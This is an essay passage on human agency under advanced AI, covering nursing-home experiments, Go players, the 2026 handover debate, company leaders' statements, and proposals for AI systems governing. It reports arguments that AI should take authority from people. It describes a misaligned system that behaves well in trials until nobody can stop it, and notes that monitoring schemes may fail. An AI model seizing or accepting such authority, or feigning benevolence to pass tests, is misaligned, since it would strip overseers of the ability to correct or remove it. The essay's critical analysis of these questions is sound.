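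Yudkowsky worried that the value of help would depend on the exact reasoning inside the AI. A reader suggested a simpler test, asking what the AI would have done if the person being helped had worked more or less. This seems better, partly because outsiders could check it. For example, residents' decisions about how to spend a yearly grant have consequences if a town's AI system gives every district the same amount, but not if it quietly makes up for each district's mistakes, even though residents may hold the same meetings in both cases.

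Stable rules also let people fail. A district that spends its grant on a fountain may have no money left when the school roof leaks, and a system that always repairs the roof is again making up people's losses for them. A compromise would be to guarantee everyone food, shelter and medical care and leave the rest to them. Few people would mind that their survival no longer depended on their effort.

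Another reader doubted that the rules could stay simple. Rules that improved life in all the ways people care about might be so complicated that living under them would be like living under an alien mind. Someone replied that people can predict judges fairly well, even though a judge's thinking is complex, because judges and the people predicting them think in similar ways. The same person conceded that a mind smarter than a human one would be harder to predict.

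Even simple rules would leave people dominated, in Pettit's sense, if the superintelligence could change those rules at will. Yudkowsky's own picture in *What I Think, If Not Why* eventually avoids this, because the superintelligence sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it any more. People would presumably then decide the large questions for themselves, so this is a much more modest proposal than giving up those questions for good.

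### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Rules like these can make effort effective, but they don't give anyone a reason to make the effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), distinguishing "shallow redundancy", in which machines do all the paid work, from "deep redundancy", in which leisure loses much of its practical purpose too. Someone who runs to keep fit could take a pill instead. Someone studying Italian could have the knowledge put straight into her brain, and a machine might bring up children better than their parents can. Retired people already show that life without a job can go well, but they still have gardens that need weeding and grandchildren who need looking after.

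Bostrom offered several answers. Pleasure and rich experiences need no further purpose, and people do some things for their own sake. They can also adopt goals that require their own effort, such as climbing a mountain on foot, where a helicopter would be no use. Other purposes come from other people and from shared traditions. A machine can't keep a widow's promise to her husband that she would tend his grave, and a better singer can't take her place if a friend wants her to sing at his wedding.

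For agency, purposes that come from other people seem the most secure. The climber can drop her goal on a wet morning with little consequence, but if the widow misses her friend's wedding, her absence matters to him, and no technology could have taken her place. Such purposes last only while people still want one another's company and efforts. If the friend came to prefer a machine's singing, the widow would lose that purpose.

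In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work but warns that automation could cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. He favours a "virtual utopia", in which people pursue games and other projects whose stakes they set themselves. It doesn't have to involve computers, so a chess club with wooden boards would count. The philosopher Bernard Suits had defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole by hand but agrees not to. Better machines can't make such obstacles pointless, because the obstacles never served a practical purpose, and players still gain real skill and friendships.

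Suits was less sure that games would be enough. Near the end of *The Grasshopper* (1978), the inhabitants of a utopia discover that their lives consist only of games and decide that such lives are hardly worth living. They convince themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again, and eventually they ban the computers. The story is fictional but plausible, because many people want to do things that others need, and games don't provide that.

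### Choosing a plant and a film night

Many people already live in places where others settle the large questions. In a nursing home, managers decide the budget, staffing and medical care, and residents may control little more than their own rooms. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested whether giving residents slightly more choice would help them.

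The administrator of a nursing home in Connecticut told residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives. They could choose a night to watch a film, and each received a plant to look after. On another floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and nurses watered the plants. The residents given more responsibility became more alert and active than the others and had a greater sense of well-being. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* records that their average happiness rating rose from 6.31 to 6.65 within about a month, while the other floor's fell from 5.99 to 5.84.

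The experiment became famous for its follow-up. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents (15 per cent) on the floor with more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of the 44 (30 per cent) on the other floor. Langer and Rodin first reported a z-score of 3.14, which would mean that chance was very unlikely to produce so large a gap. They later published a correction that reduced the score to about 1.7 and called for "a more cautious interpretation". In an email discussion with fellow psychologist McKelvie, Christopher Green put the corrected p-value at 0.08, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8 per cent of the time. According to McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, other scholars had cited the study 848 times and the correction only six.

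Hall concludes in *Hotels and houseplants* that there was no true effect on deaths, but the figures don't show that either. The odds of dying were 2.4 times as high on the floor with less responsibility, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.85 to 6.7, which includes both no effect and a very large one. Even this interval is too narrow, because Langer and Rodin assigned one whole floor to each treatment instead of assigning residents individually. As Hall points out, one floor might have had more sunshine, kinder staff or fitter residents.

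McKelvie replied to Green that deaths were only a small part of the results and that the rest still looked respectable. That is fair, but the happiness ratings covered just 45 people, about half of those in the study. The experiment also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell whether the choices, the plant or the encouraging speech made the difference. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* describes a similar experiment with only 28 residents, too few to settle the matter. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues more generally in *Freakonomics does it again (not in a good way)* (2024) that when a researcher's findings keep surprising mainstream scientists, people should take more seriously the possibility that the findings are wrong.

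The psychologist Richard Schulz ran a better-controlled experiment, also published in 1976. He randomly divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups of ten, and students visited three of the groups over about two months. Residents in the first group decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. Those in the second had no say but knew in advance when the student would come, and those in the third got visits at random. The fourth group had no visits. The residents who controlled the visits ended up healthier and more active than those who had random visits or none, but so did the residents who only knew when to expect a visitor. Schulz found no significant difference between the first two groups.

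This supports part of Yudkowsky's case for stable rules, because people seem to do better when they know what to expect. It also shows why well-being is a poor measure of agency, since the residents who got a timetable gained just as much despite having no influence over it.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents two, two and a half and three and a half years after the visits stopped, and reported the results in 1978. The groups that had benefited had declined sharply, while the others had stayed much the same. Langer and Rodin's residents still seemed to be doing better after 18 months. One possible reason is that they had learned to see themselves as responsible for their lives, and nobody took that responsibility away, whereas the visits depended on a researcher who left. This is only a guess, because each group had just ten people. Still, anyone who plans to give people small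 areas of control should consider what happens if those people later lose it.

More recent research gives more evidence about what residents want than about what makes them live longer. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, a review, reports that residents care about choosing their food, clothes, bedtimes and visitors, and regard such choices as a sign of respect. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* describes homes that had fewer adverse health events after letting residents direct more of their daily routine, though these homes also changed their layout and atmosphere. But *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents*, a review of 41 studies, found that residents want a say in far-reaching decisions as well as daily ones.

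### After the machines got better

Go players have faced stronger machines since 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Lee retired three years later and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player, there would be an entity nobody could defeat.

Most professional Go players kept playing after AI surpassed them, and their play improved. In "Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty" (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's chances of winning after each move with those after the program's preferred move. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also made more moves that nobody had previously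 played in the same position, and these new moves tended to be better than earlier ones had been when they were new.

The study used a program to rate the quality of moves, so a player could score well by memorising the openings it rated highly. A move that was new to human games could also have come from a machine. The results therefore don't show that players became more inventive on their own, but they are evidence against the idea that people stop trying or improving once a machine is better. Go is well suited to continued human effort because tournaments can ban computers and spectators want to know which person will win.

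Mathematicians can't protect their work with a rule like that. By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had pursued for decades, and once a theorem has been proved, nobody else can be the first to prove it. William Thurston's "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) describes a small human precedent. Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, had proved a series of dramatic results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, he recalled, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject because he was "cleaning it out". People left the field even though Thurston thought that plenty of interesting questions remained.

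Thurston came to believe that mathematicians' main product is human understanding, and later put more effort into helping others think about a new subject than into collecting theorems. If he is right, mathematicians still have something to do after an AI proves a theorem, because no machine can understand the proof for them. This is a real purpose, but a smaller one than many of them had. A mathematician who works through a machine's proof exercises judgement and skill, and may enjoy it as much as her own research. Unlike that research, though, it adds to what others know only if she explains the proof to people who would not otherwise have understood it.

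### Zhou's objection

Jack Despain Zhou's essay *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) is a personal account of effort losing its point. A friend of Zhou's had asked Claude to improve a tool-assisted speedrun of the video game *Pokémon Blue*, a sequence of button presses prepared with software to finish the game as fast as possible. The friend, who had never run the game before, had a world record after a couple of days of prompting. Zhou had also once written that his artistic skills would always be minimal, partly because of AI.

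Zhou still had the paper, the time and the freedom to draw, but AI weakened his reason to begin. He believes the only future worth building is one that lets people perfect themselves, and that a future in which AI solves all their problems would not do that. This is a stronger objection to local agency than any complaint about particular choices, because people could keep every private option they have now and still find few worth taking up.

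Danaher has a good answer for the speedrun, which is that players can keep a separate table for records set without AI, just as chess players keep computers out of tournaments. This answer works less well for the rest of life. Zhou describes looking forward to a talk and finding the speaker's slides full of text that Claude had obviously written. He also hears Claude in videos and sees it in articles from serious institutions. Each of these people chose individually to use an assistant, but together they replaced many different voices with one, and Zhou can't undo that by writing his own essays.

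Zhou also gives some evidence against the bleakest version of his view. When he shows Claude Fable 5.2 his unpublished essays, it can often identify him as the author, and sometimes ten or twelve messages are enough. He can no longer write anonymously, but he is proud that years of work gave him a voice of his own. Claude may be able to imitate that voice, but it exists only because he built it, so the effort was still worthwhile.

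But Zhou developed his voice before AI could write well, and most of the Go professionals whose play improved had learned the game before AlphaGo. Children who can get a good drawing from AI in seconds are a harder case, because they may not put up with several years of making bad ones. Evidence that pupils learn less when a chatbot helps them is a reason to worry, but it can't show whether they will stop wanting to learn. Parents and teachers would probably matter more than any rule about AI, because children often take up difficult things to be like someone they admire.

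### Where local choice runs out

People can preserve much of their agency through local choices. A resident who brings up a child, leads a choir or learns to play Go forms her own aims, chooses for her own reasons and changes what happens to people she cares about. This meets the full definition of agency on a small scale, but only if the system leaves her real alternatives and lets her actions have consequences. A fixed grant does this, unlike a top-up that offsets whatever she gains or loses.

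Arguably, she also gives up very little in exchange. Her vote hardly ever decides an election, even in a small town, and she has even less influence on the course of civilisation. She would hardly notice losing that influence, and would miss it far less than the choir, which takes up every Thursday evening.

This argument leaves out what people can do together. A few hundred residents acting together could have saved the night bus, though none of them could have done it alone. If the system decides every public question, they lose what Bandura called collective agency, and more private choices can't make up for that. Clubs and choirs would keep people in practice at arguing and organising, which would be useful if they ever had to govern themselves again, but until then they couldn't use those skills on anything larger.

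There is also no clear line between large questions and small ones. Where a railway goes can determine whether someone can visit her sister every Sunday. How to bring up a child may seem like a small question, but it becomes a large one when most families use AI tutors and a village wants to refuse them. Someone has to decide which questions count as large. If the AI system does, it also decides how much local agency people have, and it can reduce it later. The residents in Schulz's study similarly had no say when the study ended and they lost control of their visits.

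How much people lose also depends on what sort of question they give up. Yudkowsky wrote that someone trying to cure cancer shouldn't mind whether a person or an AI finds the cure. That seems right, even though some researchers would lose the project of a lifetime. An AI system could also forecast rents, traffic and school places if the town stayed small or took in 50,000 newcomers. But which plan the town should choose also depends on what sort of town the residents want to live in, and many of them won't know that until they have argued about it with their neighbours.

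## Arguments for and against handing authority to AI

Some people think AI systems should settle even the questions that depend on what sort of town or country people want. The writer Scott Alexander defended a form of this view in "Against Against Handover", an October 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander separates two positions that critics tend to combine. Successionists want AI to replace people as rulers of the Earth, even if people suffer for it. Handoverists put people's interests first, but think that putting aligned AI systems in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and thinks almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism.

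### Five versions of handover

Alexander named five versions: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first four names recall familiar institutions, and their table entries for what people would keep are inferences from those institutions. The last row, God, follows Alexander's own description.

| Version | What the name recalls | What people would still decide | Whether they could take the authority back |
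|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | The Turkish army as guardian of Atatürk's republic | Everything within fixed limits | Only if the limits let them remove the guardian |
| President Claude | An elected head of government | Laws, and who holds the office next | Yes, while elections continue and officials obey the result |
| Parliament of Angels | A legislature of benevolent AI systems | Perhaps who sits in it | Only if they can still elect or dissolve it |
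| Night Watchman | A minimal state that only prevents violence, theft and fraud | Nearly everything else | Probably not, if the AI controls all serious force |
| God | An all-powerful ruler | Whatever the AI leaves to them | Only if the AI agrees |

Turkish officers overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and forced others out in 1971 and 1997. Each time they eventually let civilians govern again. If an AI system guarded a town's constitution in this way, the town would run its own affairs until the council tried something forbidden, such as cancelling elections. The difficult case is a council that votes to remove the system. If the system treats that vote as an attack on the constitution, the town can never end the arrangement. Turkey's elected governments greatly reduced the army's political role in the 2000s, but a town might have less leverage over an AI system, which might not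 need pay or recruits as an army does.

A Claude presidency would be the easiest version of AI authority to reverse, because presidents have fixed terms and share power with legislatures and courts. But an election removes a president only if the police and ministries obey the winner. If the police and ministries ran on the same AI system as the president, voters would be relying on the system they had voted out to carry out the result.

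A parliament of AI systems could offer more protection if its members really differed. Suppose three systems must all agree before acting, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being badly misaligned. If their faults are independent, the chance that all three are misaligned is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But if half of each system's risk comes from a shared flaw in training methods, the chance is just over 5 per cent, about 50 times as high.

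The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a night-watchman state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as the most extensive state that respects people's rights. The Night Watchman, an AI in that role, would make far fewer decisions than the president, but people might find it much harder to remove because it would need enough power to stop any group from using force, including a group trying to switch it off. Handing over fewer decisions therefore doesn't necessarily make them easier to take back.

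In the God version, once people were convinced that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they would let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo (2026), a scientist and writer, thinks Alexander favours this version, and *Handing over humanity* quotes the instruction Alexander would give the AI: "please arrange the world as you see fit". The AI might leave people a great deal to decide, and might even give up power if they asked. But both would be its choice, so giving the instruction would be the last decision people could be sure of making.

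### The handover in AI 2040

Teslo finds the most concrete account of handover in *AI 2040*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, but they delay it until 2040. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) introduced the plan as a wish list.

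The delay depends on a verified deal between the United States and China to ban "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems rapidly build more and more capable successors. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, people would use the extra decade to solve alignment, spread the power of AI widely and keep the process reversible.

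This answers several objections to a quick handover, because people would have years to test AI systems and could still stop. But only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments listen to people partly because they need workers and taxpayers, people would have lost much of their leverage well before 2040. They might keep the legal right to refuse superintelligence at the end of the decade, but have little means of pressuring leaders who ignored them. Spreading power widely would therefore have to replace the influence that people now get from their jobs.

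### Government as a service

Alexander's view of the state as mainly a service provider makes handing authority to AI seem much less strange. Few residents care who runs the waterworks as long as the water is clean. If courts, clinics and tax offices are services too, people should want the best provider, and having an AI system run them all would be an improvement if it did so better than officials could.

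This argument is convincing for the waterworks, because residents agree on what they want from it. But governments also settle disagreements about goals, such as how big the town should be, and a better service can't do that. Customers can change supplier or complain to a regulator, whereas a government that had taken over everything would itself be the regulator.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper thought it more useful to ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage than to ask who should rule, as political thinkers had done since Plato. He wanted people to be able to remove a government without bloodshed. On this view, people should keep that ability even if they find a wiser ruler.

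### The cost of refusing

The strongest practical argument for handing authority to AI is that people die when humans keep doing tasks that AI could do more safely. In an Axios report on the debate, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, describes how supporters use the example of self-driving cars to argue that once there is statistical evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less, or not at all. If AI systems can likewise prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give them control looks irrational or even unethical.

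One argument for handing authority to AI is that it could save many lives. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.19 million people die on the roads each year. If self-driving cars everywhere could prevent four fifths of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 950,000 preventable deaths. Someone who prefers human drivers for the sake of human agency would have to justify accepting those deaths.

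*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), makes the fullest case for handing over government as well. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people have only modest amounts of any virtue, while designers could in principle build AI systems with as much as they liked. On this view, AI systems would also be better at difficult decisions, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them in competition, and could decide quickly enough to handle threats that develop faster than people can think.

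Bentham's Bulldog adds that nearly every past society did something terrible, such as slavery, conquest or torture, without recognising it as wrong, and that it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. People might create huge numbers of conscious digital minds and neglect their suffering, much as most people now give no thought to the suffering of wild animals. AI advisers might not be enough to prevent this, because people often ignore moral advice they don't like. Bentham's Bulldog therefore wants to hand authority to AI systems that reason about ethics and change their values when they find good arguments.

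Under the proposal, people should first have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, have stable preferences, and are better at philosophy than the best humans. Before taking over most decisions, the systems should be far more intelligent than people and have handled smaller responsibilities well, such as running a company. They should also be unwilling to lock in their current values. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that today's models don't meet these conditions, though he would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if the model were coherent enough for the job.

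### Whether AI systems have claims of their own

People might also owe it to AI systems themselves to hand over authority. In "A new control problem?" (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned the usual view that more control over AI is always better. Self-control is a virtue, but wanting full control over another person is wrong. Nyholm argued that the more robots resemble people, the more troubling it becomes to want complete control over them, at least symbolically. Control over an AI system that worked as an extension of oneself could be more like self-control, and so easier to defend.

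In the essay "Consider granting AIs freedom" (2024), the researcher Matthew Barnett proposed letting AI systems own things, make contracts and choose their work. Barnett argued that systems with goals of their own would have a reason to deceive or rebel if people treated them as property, and that these freedoms would give them more reason to obey the law. The proposal would protect people as well as AI systems, but it could also lead to a gradual handover of control, because systems that earn and invest faster than people would come to own more and more.

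Bentham's Bulldog goes further and suggests giving AI systems political rights. These systems could eventually become so numerous that they would make nearly all decisions. He sees this as an extension of the liberal tradition, since earlier generations also gave the vote to people they had wrongly excluded.

The comparison has an obvious weakness, because AI models, unlike adult citizens, can be copied quickly. In a town of 10,000 voters, a company that ran 10,001 copies of its model would gain a majority, and the copies would probably all vote the same way. The outcome would depend on who could afford the most computer chips. A rule that gave one vote to each model, however many copies existed, would only encourage developers to make many slightly different models.

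If AI systems can suffer, they may have strong claims against mistreatment, and people might owe them a way to be heard. But a claim to decent treatment is different from a claim to govern. Children, for example, have rights that nobody may violate, but they can't vote. Nyholm's argument, too, gives people a reason not to dominate AI systems that resemble persons, or not to build them at all, but no reason to let them rule.

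### Where the driving comparison fails

People can trust a self-driving car because they can count its crashes. In "Driving to Safety" (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars must travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a self-driving fleet has the same death rate r, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 per cent when n = 3/r, which is about 275 million miles. A fleet that drives that far without a death has shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

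No country could test a government this way, because it can't run hundreds of handovers and count the failures. Trials in companies and towns would help, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests, but they would take place while people could still correct the system, which they couldn't do after a full handover. A system that only pretends to be benevolent would have a strong incentive to behave well in the trials.

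Suppose people are 90 per cent sure that a system is benevolent, and think there is a 10 per cent chance that it will behave well only until nobody can stop it. Either kind of system would pass every behavioural test. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is benevolent after it passes is 0.9 × 1/(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9, the same as before, no matter how many tests it passes. Only evidence that would look different in the two cases can raise that probability, such as a reliable reading of the system's motives from its internal workings.

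Teslo asks how people could determine that a godlike AI was benevolent. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this is a reason to wait, not an objection in principle, because in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. The reply is fair, but it means the argument from virtue doesn't support handing authority to any system whose motives people can't yet check, however good its record.

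The comparison also leaves out who chooses the destination. A passenger in a self-driving taxi hands over only the task of driving. She says where she wants to go, can tell whether she has arrived, and can take the bus tomorrow. If the taxi also chose the destination, a perfect safety record would be much less reassuring, because the taxi might take her safely every day to places she didn't want to go.

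People can usually take back a task they have handed over, because they still hold the goal and can compare the results with it. They may not be able to take back the choice of goals, because the system then decides what counts as good results and whether the arrangement should continue. But a task can also become impossible to take back if nobody remembers how to do it, as could happen with the town's power grid, and a country can let a president choose some goals for a fixed term and then take that power back. So the example of the cars supports delegating even very large tasks to AI systems, but only while people keep the practical power to take them back.

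This also means that refusing handover would lose far fewer lives than the figure for road deaths suggests. An AI system can design a cancer drug, warn of an earthquake or drive a bus without deciding what sort of society people should live in, and most of the lives that supporters of handover hope to save depend on tasks of this kind. Handover itself would save additional lives only where people kept choosing badly despite good tools and good advice. People do this often, so refusing would still lead to deaths that handover could have prevented.

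### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future run by people would have less than 1 per cent of the value of the best possible future, because people would probably never use the resources of space well. Numbers like these can make handover look attractive even when it is very likely to fail. If a future run by people is worth 1, a successful handover 100 and a failed one 0, the handover is worth attempting if its chance of success is above 1 per cent.

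That result assumes that failure is worth no less than zero, but a misaligned system might fill the galaxy with suffering. If failure is worth −100, the handover is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50.5 per cent. The result also depends on the guess about human-run futures, which nobody has a good way to check.

Large stakes are also a reason to wait. Suppose a handover today has a 90 per cent chance of success, and another 50 years of research would raise that to 99 per cent. If success is worth 100 and failure 0, handing over now is worth 90 and waiting is worth 99, minus whatever is lost through the delay. If the future lasts a million years, 50 years are only 0.005 per cent of it. The loss matters much more to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because many of them would die during the delay. But the argument about space resources concerns the distant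 future, which makes a hurried handover hard to defend on those grounds. Bentham's Bulldog leaves the timing open, though he worries that blocking handover in the short term would make it less likely ever to happen.

Under his condition against lock-in, the systems would keep revising their values, but they would decide on the revisions themselves. If they reached a terrible conclusion through reasoning that convinced them, people could only offer counterarguments. Open-minded systems would certainly be better rulers than closed-minded ones, but people still couldn't remove them from power.

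Mistakes about human values would be especially hard to correct after people had adapted to them. If Mitelut and colleagues are right that AI systems can reshape human preferences, people might eventually approve of an arrangement that would have horrified them beforehand. Their approval would then be weak evidence that the handover had gone well.

### Who has agreed to it

Teslo doesn't see how the plan would get the consent of most of humanity. The people who might carry out a handover work at a few companies, mostly in one American city, and everyone else would have to live with the result.

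Support for handing authority to AI seems much more common among people who work on AI than elsewhere. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the major companies hold some version of this view, with a higher share among people in core roles inside those companies. Teslo, a writer, made the estimate after three weeks in San Francisco, without a survey. It includes both people who would welcome a benevolent superintelligence and people who are merely resigned to one.

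Williams (2026) calls handover extremely unpopular with the public in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. That is very plausible, but the available polls mostly cover other questions. Reuters and Ipsos found in 2026 that 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, which probably has more to do with electricity bills than with who governs. The closest evidence is a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. In it, 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Those who want proof first could still accept a handover to a system that met that standard.

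Bentham's Bulldog offers several replies to the complaint about consent. People already hand power to elected representatives, exclude children from voting, and let experts choose cancer treatments without asking the public. Democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. And if digital minds vastly outnumber people, a system that protects them could benefit billions of minds for every person who loses a vote.

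These comparisons aren't very close. Voters can dismiss their representatives, and children grow up and make their own decisions. Patients and doctors agree that they want to cure the cancer, so expertise can settle most of the remaining questions. The argument about digital minds is stronger, but it assumes that such minds will be conscious and that AI rulers will look after them better than people would. It also assumes that only putting AI in charge can protect them, but people could instead pass laws against abusing them or create fewer of them.

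He also suggests a compromise in which people keep the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Many people might accept this, since few have plans that extend beyond the solar system. Bales described a very similar division as a case of disenfranchisement. Unless people could enforce the agreement, their share would also depend on the continued goodwill of much more powerful AI systems, and Pettit and Sparrow object to that kind of dependence.

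Even a worldwide referendum would not fully solve the problem. If 70 per cent of voters approved a permanent handover, the other 30 per cent would lose any chance of reversing the decision later, and people born afterwards would never have had a vote. A majority can reasonably bind a minority for a few years because the minority can win the next vote. Holding regular votes on whether to continue the handover would avoid most of this objection, as long as those votes could end it.

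### What the company leaders said

The argument became public in the autumn of 2026. On 22 October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, said in a lecture at Harvard that the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of companies and governing bodies (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He said people shared this view because they felt it was inevitable, not because they agreed it was good. On 18 November, OpenAI published an essay based on the lecture, *The Silent Consensus*, in which Ball (2026) notes that the views are his own. In a Time opinion article on 1 December, *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) warned that key decisions across global society could soon pass from people to machines.

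Mills reported on 25 November that, according to people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to values derived from people's own. But he had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An old Anthropic slide, made public through a lawsuit, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

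Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political reasons while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

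Other leaders took different positions:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea".
- Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a handover of society to AI.
- Elon Musk expects people to become like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives, though he also supports connecting human brains to computers so that people can keep up. Teslo quotes Musk describing the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a "great success condition" for humanity as its "biological bootloader", the small program that starts a larger one.

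Musk's remark is closer to successionism than to handoverism, because the success it describes need not benefit people. Altman, Wang and Amodei all reject handing society over to AI, and they differ less than the headlines suggested.

Williams doubts Amodei's denial, arguing that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh, for instance, reports that the co-founder Tom Brown spoke in 2025 of expecting a "handoff". But in *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements and doubts that the slide had full company approval. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also rejected the view that Ball described.

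The remarks Mills collected mostly concern tasks, so they don't contradict Amodei's denial. Amodei's description of an economy run by AI systems comes closer to government by AI, but he offered it as one possibility. Williams has a better case about Anthropic than about Amodei, since his colleagues can hold a view that he rejects. None of this shows what anyone would do if a superintelligence were ready and a competitor were about to use one. Every company involved also had commercial reasons to sound reassuring, and Anthropic was selling shares to the public that same month.

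### Whether handover is coming anyway

One engineer at a leading AI company told Teslo that he did not prefer permanent human disempowerment but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. The usual reason is that a government or company that refused to hand authority to AI would fall behind competitors that did. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that organisations have succeeded over recent decades by giving more and more of themselves to machines, whatever their original goals.

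Bentham's Bulldog thinks people will probably lose control of most of the important decisions in the long run, so the useful question is which AI systems will make them. He thinks people probably can't stay in charge without very strong central coordination. He also thinks it would be better for reflective AI systems to decide than for AI systems to lock in something like today's values or take control without anyone shaping their values.

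Even if handing authority to AI is likely, that doesn't justify it. A war may be likely too, and that is a reason to try to prevent it. If handover were certain, there would be no need to recommend it. In practice, its supporters predict that competition will force everyone to hand over authority unless someone restrains that competition. In *AI 2040*, the Chinese and American governments do restrain it for ten years, so *AI 2040* must assume that the race is at least partly a matter of choice.

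The belief can also be self-fulfilling. Engineers who think their work makes no difference have less reason to refuse it or to ask governments to intervene. Teslo says that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. One would expect this if each company wanted to slow down only if the others did too, and a law or treaty could change that situation. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, notes that those who call superintelligence inevitable often present themselves as the only people who can make it safe. This is a reason to check their prediction carefully, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

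Mowshowitz accepts that handover is deeply unwanted and challenges its opponents to describe something better. He thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence at all, is either worse or too unstable to last. In his view, most company leaders know that people don't want a handover, have no better solution, and hope that wiser AI systems will help find a democratic one.

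Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, proposes one alternative. He wants people to keep control by using monitoring and trusted AI systems, and to ensure that aligned systems stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. Barak himself says that people will fail at this on the current path and quickly lose control. Mowshowitz replies that the plan would need a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce.

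Parekh hopes instead for billions of AI systems that work for eight billion people, with no single system in charge. This would remove the danger of one all-powerful ruler, but it wouldn't by itself keep people in control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that systems that each obey someone can still combine to push people out of decisions. Parekh would need to explain what stops the most capable systems, or their owners, from gaining decisive influence.

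Mowshowitz's challenge is a good one, and many statements about keeping people in charge don't meet it. But handover has not met it either, because it needs a reliable test of benevolence that nobody has, and a hurried handover could be the least stable plan if the system turned out to be misaligned. An alternative also doesn't have to last forever to be worth choosing. If an arrangement kept people in charge for 30 years, they could use that time to improve their tests, debate what they want, and find a better arrangement or decide on a handover with much more knowledge.

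Refusing to build superintelligence has the same practical weakness as Barak's plan, because a country that stops must be able to trust that others have stopped too. Both require governments to detect cheating and respond before the cheater gains a decisive lead. A careful handover requires this too, because otherwise the first developer to skip the tests would decide for everyone.

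## Arrangements meant to keep people able to decide

Most people who reject a handover still want AI systems to run power grids, read scans and design drugs. They need arrangements that let a society delegate a great deal and still change course. Companies, governments and researchers have proposed several, and four tests help to compare them:

- People set the goals, and can add options that the system did not offer.
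- They can judge the results, using some information that does not come from the system.
- They could manage without the system for as long as it would take to replace it.
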